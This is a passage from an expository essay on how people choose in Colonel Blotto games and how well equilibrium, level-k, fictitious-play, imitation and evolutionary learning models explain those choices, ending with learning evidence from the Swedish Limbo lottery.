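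Bland and Turocy (2024) compare two ways of estimating λ. A researcher can solve the model for many values of λ and see which solution best fits the data. Or the researcher can calculate each strategy's payoff against the choices people actually made and check how strongly the choices depend on these payoffs. The second way suits Blotto, because Arad and Rubinstein report the scores. These are four of the students' allocations, in exactly this order of fields:

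| Allocation | Share of students | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20-20-20-20-20-20 | 11.4% | 2.33 |
| 30-30-30-30-0-0 | 4.4% | 2.87 |
| 21-21-21-21-21-15 | 1.5% | 3.19 |
| 2-31-31-31-23-2 | 0.02% | 3.83 |

If λ is positive, allocations with higher scores should be more common, but among these four they are less common. About 525 students chose the equal split and one chose the winning allocation. Explaining that difference would require a λ of about −4, which would mean that players favored lower scores. These four allocations are not a random sample, and across all choices there may still be some tendency to avoid very bad ones. But the logit model cannot explain why a low-scoring allocation was the most popular unless it includes an additional reason to choose simple allocations.

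A researcher could assume that errors are more likely to favour some allocations than others, but this can explain anything. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that the general quantal response model can fit any distribution of choices in any simultaneous-move game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The logit version is testable because it fixes the form of the errors in advance. A level-k model with an unrestricted level-0 rule has the same weakness as the general quantal response model.

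### Equilibrium between features

Arad and Rubinstein's 2019 paper calls a stable combination of strategy features a multidimensional equilibrium. It keeps a different part of the idea of equilibrium, in that players have correct beliefs about the features of each other's strategies but don't know which particular strategies to expect.

Formally, let u(s, d) be the average payoff of strategy s when the opponent is equally likely to choose any strategy with the combination of features d. Then d is a multidimensional equilibrium if

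max u(s, d) over all s with features d ≥ u(s′, d) for every s′ that differs from d in one feature.

Arad and Rubinstein call the equilibrium global if no strategy does better, even one that differs in several features. They intend the formula to approximate how someone might reason about one feature at a time, and they don't claim that players carry out these calculations.

Their simplest example has five territories, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each of two players claims either one territory or two. If their claims overlap, neither gets anything, and otherwise each receives the total value of what they claimed. Suppose players think about how many territories to claim and whether to avoid the two least valuable ones. There are four combinations of features:

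| What opponents do | Best reply with the same features | Better reply with one feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim one territory, either 1 or 2 | 2, which earns 1 | 5, which earns 5 |
| Claim two, including 1 or 2 | 2 and 5, which earn 2 | 4 and 5, which earn 3.86 |
| Claim two, avoiding 1 and 2 | Any pair, which earns 0 | 5, which earns 1.67 |
| Claim one, avoiding 1 and 2 | 5, which earns 3.33 | None |

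Only the last combination is an equilibrium. A player who claims a second valuable territory, taking both 4 and 5, earns 3 instead of 3.33, because that claim is more likely to overlap with the opponent's. A player who chooses a less valuable territory can earn only 2. But a player who changed both features at once could claim 2 and 5 and earn 4.67, so the equilibrium is not global and is stable only if players never do this. It is also not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who is sure that nobody claims territory 2 can safely add it to their own claim.

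For the three-field Blotto game described earlier, the multidimensional equilibrium is to reinforce two fields, with amounts that neither rise nor fall steadily. In a Nash equilibrium with many troops, players reinforce 1.5 fields on average and sometimes choose rising or falling amounts. These predictions differ, so an experiment with experienced players could distinguish between the two concepts.

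If the number of reinforced fields is the only feature considered in the six-field game, reinforcing three is an equilibrium, because the chain of best responses calculated earlier stops there. Reinforcing four fields was more common and more successful in 2012, but first plays cannot test a concept meant for experienced players. Some games have no such equilibrium. For example, a version of the tennis coach game where better players cost more has none at some levels of cost.

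### What a fair comparison would require

Crawford and colleagues report that level-k models often predict people's first choices better than equilibrium does. Testing this in Blotto would require comparing the models on the same choices and in the same detail. Showing that equilibrium mispredicts the last digits while some level-k model correctly predicts the share of equal splits would not be enough.

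The standard way to compare the models is to calculate the probability that each assigns to people's choices. Exact equilibrium gives 120-0-0-0-0-0 a probability of zero, so one inattentive player who chooses it is enough to rule equilibrium out. A level-k model without errors fails in the same way if anyone chooses an allocation that none of its levels would choose. Every model therefore needs an allowance for errors, which should be the same for all of them.

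A model with more adjustable parts will usually fit better, whether or not it is closer to the truth. Some of these parts are numbers that the researcher estimates, and others are decisions made before any estimation:

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Decisions by the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | Which equilibrium |
| Logit quantal response equilibrium | λ | Form of the errors |
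| Cognitive hierarchy | τ | Level-0 rule, choice among best responses |
| Level-k up to level 2, with errors | Two shares and two error rates | Level-0 rule, choice among best responses |
| Multidimensional equilibrium | None | Features |
| Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning | Shares of players at each step, for each feature | Features, starting values, proper responses, choice of allocation |

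A researcher's modeling choices can matter more than the model's parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that almost every study of level-k or cognitive hierarchy models assumes random play at level 0. Starting from the equal split instead builds the most popular Blotto allocation into the model. Nash equilibrium also leaves room for choice, because the game has so many equilibria that a researcher could select the one that fits best after seeing the data. However, no equilibrium with uniform marginal distributions could account for more than 2.4% of players choosing the equal split.

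Otsubo's *Quantal Response Equilibrium vs. Cognitive Hierarchies* compared the two models on first-round bids in an all-pay auction, estimating one parameter for each. Quantal response equilibrium fitted better. This is a reason not to assume that level-k models always describe first choices best, but one auction is little evidence about Blotto, and fitting existing data is easier than predicting new data.

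The strongest test is to estimate a model on some games and then use it, unchanged, to predict choices in others. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this for games with few strategies. Models that are too flexible do poorly on this test, because a rule tailored to one game's peculiarities tends to fail in others.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Blotto. The closest is *Lucky Numbers in Simple Games* (Wolff, 2019), which mainly studies games with four options that differ only in their labels, such as hide-and-seek. Wolff had 140 people bet on which of four labelled boxes a die would select, and called the boxes they favoured "lucky numbers". These predicted choices in the games surprisingly well. Wolff then built versions of Nash equilibrium and level-k based on the lucky numbers, and compared them with the standard versions and with a very simple rule.

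Under the simple rule, a player thinks of a lucky number and usually chooses it. With some probability, the player reconsiders and keeps it only if it is a best response to an opponent who also chooses lucky numbers. If it isn't, the player picks another option at random. The new versions of equilibrium and level-k generally beat the old ones, but neither consistently beat this rule, even though both had more parameters to estimate. The level-k version did slightly better in hide-and-seek and clearly worse in games where players try to avoid choosing the same option.

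The rule is far from a complete explanation. When the same people did the betting task and played the games, only 28% to 33% of their choices matched their own bet, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rule succeeded more because the competing models captured little strategic reasoning than because it explained people's choices well.

Wolff also had 94 people play a Blotto game with 40 troops and four labelled fields, in which whoever won more fields got €12 and the other player got €4. They played it with eleven sets of labels and received no feedback between games. Wolff added the game to test predictions derived from the simple rule, and explicitly not to compare the rule's predictive power with that of equilibrium, although the game would have suited such a comparison. The results supported those predictions. In particular, the more strongly people favoured certain labels when betting,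 the more likely the same pattern was to appear in the games.

The data for a fuller comparison already exist. Arad and Penczynski's students played both the six-field game with 120 troops and the seven-field game with 210. A researcher could estimate each model on the six-field game and use it to predict play in the seven-field game. The equilibrium with uniform marginal distributions needs no estimation. In the seven-field game, it predicts that each whole number of troops from 0 to 60 is equally likely on any field, so about 11% of the amounts have 0 as their last digit and each player wins 210/61, or 3.44, fields on average. For level-k and the theory of features, the researcher would have to specify a starting point and a way of choosing among allocations before looking at the results.

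Because equilibrium permits so many allocations, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated players who learn over millions of rounds, to see which ones the players would come to favour.

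## Whether simulated learning arrives at the allocations people choose

The learning rule in this simulation is fictitious play, in which a player treats the opponent's past choices as a forecast. Before each round, the player works out how often the opponent has chosen each strategy so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. Write yₜ for the opponent's choice in round t and ȳₜ for the average of the choices up to and including that round. After the next round, the average becomes

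ȳₜ₊₁ = ȳₜ + (yₜ₊₁ − ȳₜ)/(t + 1),

and the player best responds to the new average. This is equivalent to the definition in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022). Every past round counts equally, so each new round moves the average less than the one before. The second round makes up half of the average at that point, and the hundredth makes up 1%.

### A small game by hand

The earlier game with six troops and three fields, in which ties count as losses, is small enough to work through. If order doesn't matter, there are only seven allocations: 2-2-2, 3-2-1, 3-3-0, 4-1-1, 4-2-0, 5-1-0 and 6-0-0. Each player puts the chosen amounts on the fields in a random order, so an allocation's score is its average over all the orders. Suppose both players start with 2-2-2 and make the same choices throughout:

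| Round | Both players choose | Best responses to play so far | Fields they win on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3-3-0 | 3-3-0 or 4-1-1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4-1-1 | 3-3-0 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3-3-0 | 4-1-1 or 4-2-0 | 1.25 |

After round 2, for example, each player has seen 2-2-2 once and 3-3-0 once. Playing 4-1-1 wins 1 field against 2-2-2 and 1.67 against 3-3-0, for an average of 1.33. Playing 3-3-0 again wins 2 fields against 2-2-2 and 0.67 against 3-3-0, for the same average.

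If the players continue with 4-2-0, 4-1-1, 4-2-0, 3-3-0, 4-1-1 and 4-2-0, each choice is again a best response to the play before it. After ten rounds they have used 2-2-2 once and 3-3-0, 4-1-1 and 4-2-0 three times each. Their average play over those rounds exactly matches the equilibrium described earlier for this game, although neither player randomizes and their choices are still changing in round 10.

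### When fictitious play is sure to converge

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Her theorem covers the usual version of Blotto, where the two scores always add up to the same total, because subtracting half of that total from each score makes the game zero-sum.

The theorem doesn't cover Arad and Rubinstein's version, because every tie removes a point from the total. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play converges in some classes of games but not in general (*Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games*, 2020). Lloyd Shapley published the classic counterexample in 1964, a three-strategy game much like rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) describe how play moves away from the game's only equilibrium and ends up cycling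 through six combinations of strategies.

Fictitious play may still succeed in Blotto when both players lose tied fields. The game is nearly constant-sum when players choose varied allocations, since two random allocations tie on an average of only about 0.14 of the six fields. People tie more often because they like the same round numbers. The average score of about 2.7 in the 2012 experiment implies an average of around 0.6 tied fields per match.

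Even where convergence is certain, it may be slow. The general bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/(m + n − 2)), where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the numbers of strategies. If each player has 436,140 strategies, 50 million rounds reduce the bound by about 0.002%. Fictitious play usually converges much faster than the bound, but the bound does not show that 50 million rounds are enough. In simulations of random games with 20 moves per player, *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) found 5,000 rounds nearly sufficient to judge how often fictitious play converges. Those simulations ran 250 rounds per move, compared with about 115 rounds per allocation in the Blotto simulation.

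Fictitious play began as a way to calculate equilibria, and economists only later interpreted it as a model of learning. According to *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024), Eisen and Le Mat in 1968 described a program that computed solutions to Blotto by combining fictitious play with another method. A rule that is good at finding an equilibrium may not describe how people learn.

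### Fifty million rounds

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski acknowledge that faster methods exist for computing an equilibrium, but they wanted to simulate learning. They ignored the order of the fields, which left 436,140 allocations, and ran the simulation on a 96-core computing cluster. After 50 million rounds, the learned strategy used 11,008 of these allocations, or 2.5%.

They compared the result with the nine allocations, in a specific order, that at least 1% of the participants had chosen in 2012. Several of these nine use the same amounts in a different order, so they amount to six unordered allocations. The table also gives the shares of students and newspaper readers who chose each one in any order, as Arad and Rubinstein reported them:

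| Allocation, in any order | Rank after learning | Ranks of its orderings among people | Students | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-20-20-20-20-20 | 1 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 24-24-24-24-24-0 | 8 | 6, 9 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 40-40-40-0-0-0 | 12 | 8 | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 30-30-30-30-0-0 | 19 | 2, 3, 7 | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 21-21-21-21-21-15 | 30 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 120-0-0-0-0-0 | not in use | 4 | 4.7% | 2.4% |

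Eight of the nine popular allocations are among the top 30 after learning, and the equal split comes first on both lists. The exception is 120-0-0-0-0-0, which can never be a best response in fictitious play because it wins at most one field, while some other allocation wins at least 2.93 fields on average against any mixture of opponents.

The allocation that won both human tournaments, 2-31-31-31-23-2, appeared early in the simulation, as the 47th new best response, and ended at rank 272. No allocation would have scored better against the students, so the simulated play up to that point may have resembled the students' choices in some respects. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski think that these results fit the idea of reasoning in steps and that the connection between such reasoning and learning deserves further study.

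### How close the match is

Being in the top 30 out of 436,140 is impressive, but the eight matches are only five different allocations, because the simulation can't distinguish one order from another. It is also fairer to compare the learned ranks with how often people chose each allocation in any order. The equal split has only one possible order, while 30-30-30-30-0-0 has 15, so the people who chose it are split among several entries on the human list.

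Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five allocations make ten pairs. The students' ranking agrees with the learned one on seven pairs and disagrees on three, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The readers' ranking agrees with it on four pairs and disagrees on six, so tau is −0.2.

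With only five allocations, a random ordering would give a tau of at least 0.4 about 24% of the time and at most −0.2 about 41% of the time. The data therefore don't show that learning predicts which of the five people prefer, although they don't rule it out.

Two other popular unordered allocations, 30-30-20-20-10-10 and 30-30-29-29-1-1, are missing from the comparison because no single ordering of either reached 1%. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski don't give the learned ranks for either allocation. A fuller test would compare the learned and human frequencies of all 436,140 allocations, including the many that people rarely or never chose.

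Comparing ranks also misses large differences in frequency. About 11% of people chose the equal split. If the learned strategy is close to an equilibrium with uniform marginal distributions, it can use the equal split at most about 2.4% of the time. The simulation could then correctly rank the equal split first and still underestimate its frequency by a factor of more than four.

### Starting points and ties

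The paper's simulation section doesn't report which allocation the players started from, how they chose when they had several best responses, or whether a second run gave the same ranks. These details could matter because the game has many equilibria, and learning may approach different ones.

In the small game, the start and the way players resolve ties can alone change how much of the learned strategy is the equal split. If the players start with 3-2-1 instead of 2-2-2, they can then play 4-2-0, 3-3-0, 4-1-1 and 4-2-0, each of which is a best response to the play before it. After these five rounds, their average play is again an exact equilibrium, but this one doesn't include the equal split. Every allocation except 6-0-0 is now equally good, so the players can repeat the same five choices forever. The equal split therefore makes up 0% of the learned strategy in this run, compared with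 10% in the run that starts with 2-2-2.

If the first choice in the 120-troop game is the equal split, 408 unordered allocations tie as responses to it, so the next choice depends on how ties are broken. A program that takes the first one from a list would choose 36-21-21-21-21-0 if the list begins with the largest amounts, and 21-21-21-21-21-15 if it begins with the smallest. The 21-21-21-21-21-15 allocation is one of the five that matched.

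A single round has almost no weight in an average over 50 million rounds, so the equal split can't have ranked first just because it was played in the opening round. But the starting allocation also affects every later best response. Running the simulation from many random starting points, with ties between best responses broken at random, would show which ranks are stable.

### A simpler explanation for the overlap

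Four of the five matching allocations give the same amount to every field they use: six 20s, five 24s, four 30s and three 40s. Mathematics helps explain why fictitious play chooses them. Let h(x) be the chance that x troops win a field against the opponent's past play. If h(x)/x, the return per troop, is highest at x = 30, no allocation of 120 troops can win more than 4 × h(30) fields on average, and 30-30-30-30-0-0 wins exactly that many. The same argument applies to 20, 24 and 40, because each divides 120 exactly into no more than six parts.

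In an equilibrium with uniform marginal distributions, the return per troop is the same for every amount up to 41. When average past play is close to such an equilibrium, small irregularities determine which amount has the highest return. If that amount is 20, 24, 30 or 40, the best response divides the 120 troops equally among six, five, four or three fields. People can reach the same allocations by choosing a number of fields and dividing 120 by it. The overlap may therefore reflect the divisibility of 120 more than any similarity between human thinking and fictitious play.

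This suggests a baseline without learning, in which the troops are divided equally among one to six fields. The rule produces only six allocations, and five of them, including 120-0-0-0-0-0, are among the eight most popular. Those five make up 34% of the students' choices and 35% of the readers', compared with 32% and 38% for the five allocations that matched the learned top 30. The simple rule does about as well as the reported matches, with six guesses instead of 30. The comparison slightly favors the simple rule, because the human choices were already known and some of the other 25 learned allocations might also have been popular.

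The simple rule can't produce anything like 2-31-31-31-23-2. If fictitious play has an advantage, it is probably in predicting which allocations succeed against players who favor round numbers, but one winning allocation is too little evidence to establish that.

### Learning in the head

It would be surprising if people making a choice for the first time resembled simulated players with 50 million rounds of experience, which would take a person 190 years at two minutes per decision. But people might have brought habits from similar situations, such as dividing time among exam questions or money among projects.

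The steps in level-k reasoning may also be a kind of imagined learning, in which a player pictures a first round, responds to it, and then pictures how others would respond. In the small game, a player who starts from 2-2-2 would choose 3-3-0 after one step under both level-k and fictitious play. At the second step, a level-2 player expects 3-3-0 and chooses 4-1-1, whereas a player in fictitious play responds to an equal mixture of 2-2-2 and 3-3-0, against which 3-3-0 is as good as 4-1-1. Because its players expect a mixture, fictitious play is closer to the cognitive hierarchy model than to level-k.

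If people learn in their heads, they do so for only a few rounds, since experiments rarely find more than two or three steps of reasoning. The simulation's early rounds would then be the ones to compare with first-time choices. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski report final ranks, and their only early result is for the winning allocation, which came after 46 other new best responses. The starting point and the choice among tied responses also have the most influence in the early rounds.

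Real players can reason and learn at the same time. Reinhard Selten proved in 1991 that adding steps of reasoning to a simple learning process makes every equilibrium locally stable in a large class of games with mixed equilibria, if learning is slow enough. Frey and Goldstone (2012), in *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*, found that reasoning can also keep people away from equilibrium. They had 123 psychology students play 200 rounds in groups of two to ten. Each student chose one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle and earned a point for every other player whose number was exactly one step behind their own (or, in some groups, one step ahead). In equilibrium, everyone chooses at random.

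The students instead moved around the circle in clusters, usually to a number four to eight places beyond their last one. They also earned more than random players would have. Frey and Goldstone infer that the students reasoned about two steps ahead and added roughly half a step over a session. Their game is much simpler than Blotto, and the students saw everyone's choices after each round, but their results still show that people can gain experience and reason strategically without reaching equilibrium, even in the long run.

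### Imitation

Fictitious play requires a player to remember every past choice and calculate a best response to all of them. Imitation is much easier. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, describe a large population in which people occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen person. If the other person is earning more, they switch to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The share xₛ of people using strategy s then changes at the rate

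dxₛ/dt = xₛ(uₛ − ū),

where uₛ is the strategy's payoff and ū is the population average. This is the replicator dynamic, which biologists first used to study evolution. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and the rest decline.

If the 2012 students had played again and imitated each other, the equal split would at first have become less common, because it scored 2.33, below the average of about 2.7. The allocation 24-24-24-24-24-0 scored 3.12 and would have spread, and 2-31-31-31-23-2, which scored 3.83, would have spread fastest. Imitation would therefore have moved people away from their first choices, even though the most common of these is also the most common after 50 million rounds of fictitious play. The scores would have changed as people switched, so the equal split could later have recovered.

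The replicator dynamic never introduces a strategy that nobody uses, so a simulation that started from the 2012 choices would cover only the few thousand allocations that people chose. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) similarly reduces a Blotto game with 100 troops and five fields to a payoff table built from a few of the strongest and most common allocations among Facebook users. Such a table is easy to study, but it leaves out any better allocation that nobody has tried.

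Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also consider people who mostly compare themselves with others using similar strategies. Their example is a commuter who compares one bus route with another more often than with cycling. A strategy that earns more than the population average can then become less common because it earns less than similar strategies.

They don't discuss Blotto, but 30-30-30-30-0-0 is in this position. It scored 2.92 among the students, above the overall average but below the 3.08 average for allocations with four reinforced fields. It would spread if people compared themselves with everyone, but could decline if they mostly looked at others who had reinforced four fields. This is close to Arad and Rubinstein's idea that people think about one feature at a time. The match isn't exact, because the model sorts strategies into groups and subgroups, so someone has to decide whether to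 sort first by the number of reinforced fields or by the last digits.

Simulations with the replicator dynamic have also covered versions of Blotto in which a field's value depends on who wins the others. Play can be more predictable in these versions than in the original, so the added realism may make the game easier to learn.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm adds new strategies by combining and changing old ones. In *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Vié (2021) interprets this as social learning. Each player has 50 allocations, which the program tests against all 50 of the opponent's. The program keeps each player's best allocation and produces most of the next generation by averaging pairs of successful allocations with random weights. It replaces some allocations with completely random ones to keep exploring.

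Vié first tried the program on three fields worth 0, 1/3 and 2/3 to both players, where whoever wins more value wins the game. This is an easy test because the equilibrium needs no mixed strategy: each player puts everything on the most valuable field. The best allocations reached it within 50 generations. In a second test, with ten fields of different values, the average of the best allocations came close to a formula that gives each field troops in proportion to the square of its value. The formula comes from a game with a continuous range of fields. The evolved allocations eventually beat it, so it isn't an equilibrium strategy for the ten-field game.

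Vié judges convergence mainly by averaging the best allocations over all generations. This doesn't work for games where players need to be unpredictable. In the 120-troop game, for example, a player using the pairing strategy puts an average of 20 troops on every field but chooses the equal split only one time in 41. An average allocation of 20-20-20-20-20-20 could therefore come from people who always choose the equal split or from people who almost never do.

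The program also gives results for unequal budgets. When both players valued the fields the same way, a player with 90% or 95% of the opponent's resources concentrated more than the opponent on the valuable fields, but a player with 85% concentrated less. Most of these results come from a single sequence of random numbers, and Vié did not compare them with individual people's choices. They show that a simple evolutionary process can find sensible allocations, but don't establish that people choose the same ones.

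### Learning that never settles

With many strategies, learning may not settle down at all. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who each had 50 possible moves and payoffs drawn at random. Each player keeps a running score Qᵢ for every move i, and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). After each round the score becomes

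Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + the average payoff of i against the opponent's current mixed strategy.

A larger β makes players more sensitive to differences in past success, and a larger α makes them forget the past sooner.

In some of these games, both players' strategies settled. In others they repeated a cycle or changed chaotically, so that a move might be very common for a while and then almost disappear. Learning was most stable when the game was close to zero-sum and the players had short memories, and least stable when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values other researchers had estimated from experiments and concluded that real players may be near or inside the chaotic range. Most of those experiments involved games with few strategies.

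Blotto differs from these random games in two ways that should make learning easier. It is nearly constant-sum, and similar allocations earn similar scores, so a player who tries 30-30-30-30-0-0 also learns about 31-30-30-29-0-0, whereas in a random game players learn nothing about one move from the result of another. However, fictitious play weights all past rounds equally, and long memory made learning less stable in Galla and Farmer's simulations.

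Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in random games with many moves, the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. A Blotto tournament with thousands of entrants is simpler than this result suggests, because each entrant's score is the sum of their scores in separate two-player matches. Small games can also produce chaos; *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found it with only two strategies per player.

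The lack of a resting point may not depend much on the learning rule. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle of strategies is stable under continuous-time fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. If Blotto with lost ties has such a cycle, players could get caught in it whether they best respond to past play or imitate each other. Their method can quickly check a proposed cycle, but finding one among hundreds of thousands of allocations is much harder.

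Play can also converge in the sense Robinson proved while the players' choices keep changing, as the ten rounds of the small game showed. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting* (2024) relies on this kind of convergence in a constant-sum version of Blotto for election campaigns. It uses multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards strategies that have done well and guarantees that, over time, a player does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. When both players follow such a rule, their average strategies approach an equilibrium even if their current ones keep changing.

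An experiment that checks only whether people's allocations stop changing could therefore miss this kind of learning. Detecting it would also require tracking averages and comparing the changes between rounds with what a specific rule predicts. Researchers have done this with the daily choices of thousands of people in a lottery with 99,999 numbers.

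## Learning rules tested on a lottery with 99,999 numbers

In the Swedish lottery Limbo, players bet on whole numbers from 1 to 99,999, and the winner was the player who bet on the lowest number that no one else chose. If three people chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 5, the person who chose 2 won.

Limbo players choose a single number instead of dividing a budget as in a Blotto game. But Limbo has a very large strategy set and an equilibrium that players could not realistically calculate. Thousands of people played it every day, so it offers rare evidence on how people learn in such a game outside the laboratory.

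The state-owned gambling company Svenska Spel launched Limbo on 29 January 2007. Each bet cost 10 kronor (about one euro), players could place up to six, and the winner got at least 100,000 kronor. In *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied the first 49 days, when players placed an average of 53,783 bets a day. They also ran a laboratory version with the numbers 1 to 99 and a $7 prize in each of 49 rounds. The number of players varied, averaging 26.9. After each round, players learned the winning number but not what anyone else had chosen.

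### The equilibrium and how close players came

Low numbers beat higher ones, but other players want them for the same reason. With three players and three numbers, choosing 1 wins if neither opponent chooses it. Choosing 2 wins if the opponents both choose 1 or both choose 3, and choosing 3 wins if they both choose 1 or both choose 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, players choose 1 with probability 0.464, and 2 and 3 with probability 0.268 each. Every number then wins 28.7% of the time.

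For the full game, Östling and colleagues assume that the number of players is uncertain and follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. If pᵢ is the share of players who choose i, the chance of winning with number k is

πₖ = e^(−npₖ) × (1 − np₁e^(−np₁)) × … × (1 − npₖ₋₁e^(−npₖ₋₁)).

The first factor is the probability that nobody else chooses k. Each other factor is the probability that a particular lower number is not chosen by exactly one player. In equilibrium, πₖ is the same for every number, and players choose lower numbers more often. With 53,783 players, almost nobody should choose a number above about 5,500.

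Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2018), in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games*, used the same data to study how players learned. The table shows some of their figures, counting seven laboratory rounds as a week. They calculated the overlap with equilibrium by taking the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each number and adding these up. Because of random variation, even perfect equilibrium play would give an overlap of about 87% in the lottery and 74% in the laboratory.

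| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 7 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, average number | 4,512 | 2,963 | 2,294 | 2,484 | 2,595 |
| Lottery, median number | 1,203 | 1,552 | 1,604 | 1,936 | 2,542 |
| Lottery, overlap | 45% | 59% | 65% | 73% | 87% |
| Laboratory, average number | 8.56 | 5.24 | 5.57 | 5.84 | 5.22 |
| Laboratory, overlap | 63% | 69% | 71% | 73% | 74% |

Lottery players moved quickly towards equilibrium but did not reach it. Östling and colleagues could reject the hypothesis of equilibrium play even for the last week.

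Part of the early change may not be due to learning. Players could let a computer choose for them, and these bets are not marked in the data. The *Online Appendix for "Testing Game Theory in the Field"* reports that in the first week the computer drew numbers from 1 to 15,000 with equal probability. After that, the upper limit was the average 90th percentile of the previous seven days' bets. The new limit could have lowered the average number in the second week even if no player had changed their behavior.

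The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations* reports that organized groups had also been betting together to guarantee themselves prizes. Svenska Spel closed the game as a result on 24 March 2007, six days after the data end. The laboratory version had no computer-chosen bets or betting syndicates, so its results are important evidence that people were learning.

### What each learning rule requires players to know

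Many learning rules give every strategy a score, called its attraction, which rises when the strategy does well. If Aₖ(t) is the attraction of number k before round t, and rₖ(t) is the credit it earns in that round, then

Aₖ(t + 1) = Aₖ(t) + rₖ(t),

and a player chooses k with probability

Aₖ(t)^λ / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t)^λ.

When λ = 0, the player chooses at random. When λ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the attractions, and a larger λ puts more probability on the strategies with the highest attractions.

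In reinforcement learning, players credit their earnings only to the strategy they used. In imitation learning, they also credit strategies that earned something for others.

*Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) combines reinforcement learning with learning from beliefs. In its model, players also credit each strategy they did not use with a fraction of what it would have earned. The model can reduce to reinforcement learning if the fraction is zero, and to a weighted form of fictitious play, in which players best respond to past choices, if it is one. Camerer and Ho estimated the fraction at about a half in three sets of experimental data. Their model generally did better than either special case, but belief-based models did better in some constant-sum games, the class that includes the usual version of Blotto.

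These rules need different kinds of feedback:

| Rule | What a player needs to know after each round |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Their own choice and payoff |
| Fictitious play | What everyone chose |
| Experience-weighted attraction | What each unused strategy would have earned |
| Imitation of winners | The winning strategy |

Reinforcement learning needs the least information, but Mohlin and colleagues argue that it is far too slow for Limbo. Players placed about 2.6 million bets over the 49 days, and at most 49 won the main prize. A player who learned only from their own wins would almost never have had a reason to change how they bet.

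This argument does not account for the smaller prizes of 1,000 and 20 kronor for numbers close to the winning one. According to the online appendix, the 20-kronor prizes made up 17.5% of all bets. If this means 17.5% of the money staked, about one bet in 11 won one of them. Lottery players may therefore have had more chance to learn by reinforcement than the count of 49 winners suggests. But the laboratory version had no small prizes.

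Fictitious play and experience-weighted attraction have the opposite problem. Suppose a laboratory player chose 20 and learns that 12 won. Switching to 12 or any higher number would not have helped. A number below 12 would have won if nobody had chosen it and lost if at least two people had. The player doesn't know how many people chose each of those numbers, so they cannot calculate what the numbers would have earned.

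Lottery players could find out more, because Svenska Spel published how often people had chosen each number. Mohlin and colleagues think few players looked at these data, because they were in raw text files. According to the online appendix, the website also showed a histogram of the previous day's bets, and later the seven most popular numbers. Some players could therefore have formed reasonable beliefs about others' choices without much effort.

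On 43 of the 49 days, the lowest number nobody had chosen was above the winning number. No additional bet could have won on those days, so a player who wanted to best respond to the previous day's choices had no winning number to pick.

Mohlin and colleagues also simulated a player who knows only the winning numbers and uses them to update a belief about how spread out everyone's choices are. After 280 wins on the first day, this player bets on 281. After 922 wins on the second day, the player concludes that the bets are very spread out and chooses 1 from then on. Real players behaved very differently. The simulated player behaves more like them only if it quickly forgets earlier rounds.

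### Imitating numbers close to the winner

Mohlin and colleagues propose that players imitate the winning number and those near it. If k* is the winning number, each number k gets the credit

rₖ = max(0, 1 − |k* − k|/W) / Σᵢ max(0, 1 − |k* − i|/W).

The window W determines how far credit spreads from the winning number. Credit is largest at that number, falls linearly on both sides, and reaches zero at a distance of W. Dividing each number's credit by the sum makes the total equal to one.

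Suppose 10 wins and W = 3. Before the division, 10 gets 1, its neighbors 9 and 11 get 2/3, and 8 and 12 get 1/3. These add up to 3, so the credits are 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If there are 99 numbers with equal attractions that add up to one, and λ = 1, a player's probabilities change as follows:

| Number | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Each other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
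| Probability before | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Probability after | 6.1% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 6.1% | 0.5% |

Later wins have less effect because the attractions keep growing. With the same settings, the probability of choosing k after round t is

pₖ(t + 1) = pₖ(t) + (rₖ(t) − pₖ(t))/(t + 1).

This has the same form as the running average in fictitious play, but players average the areas around past winners instead of everybody's choices, and then copy the average instead of best responding to it.

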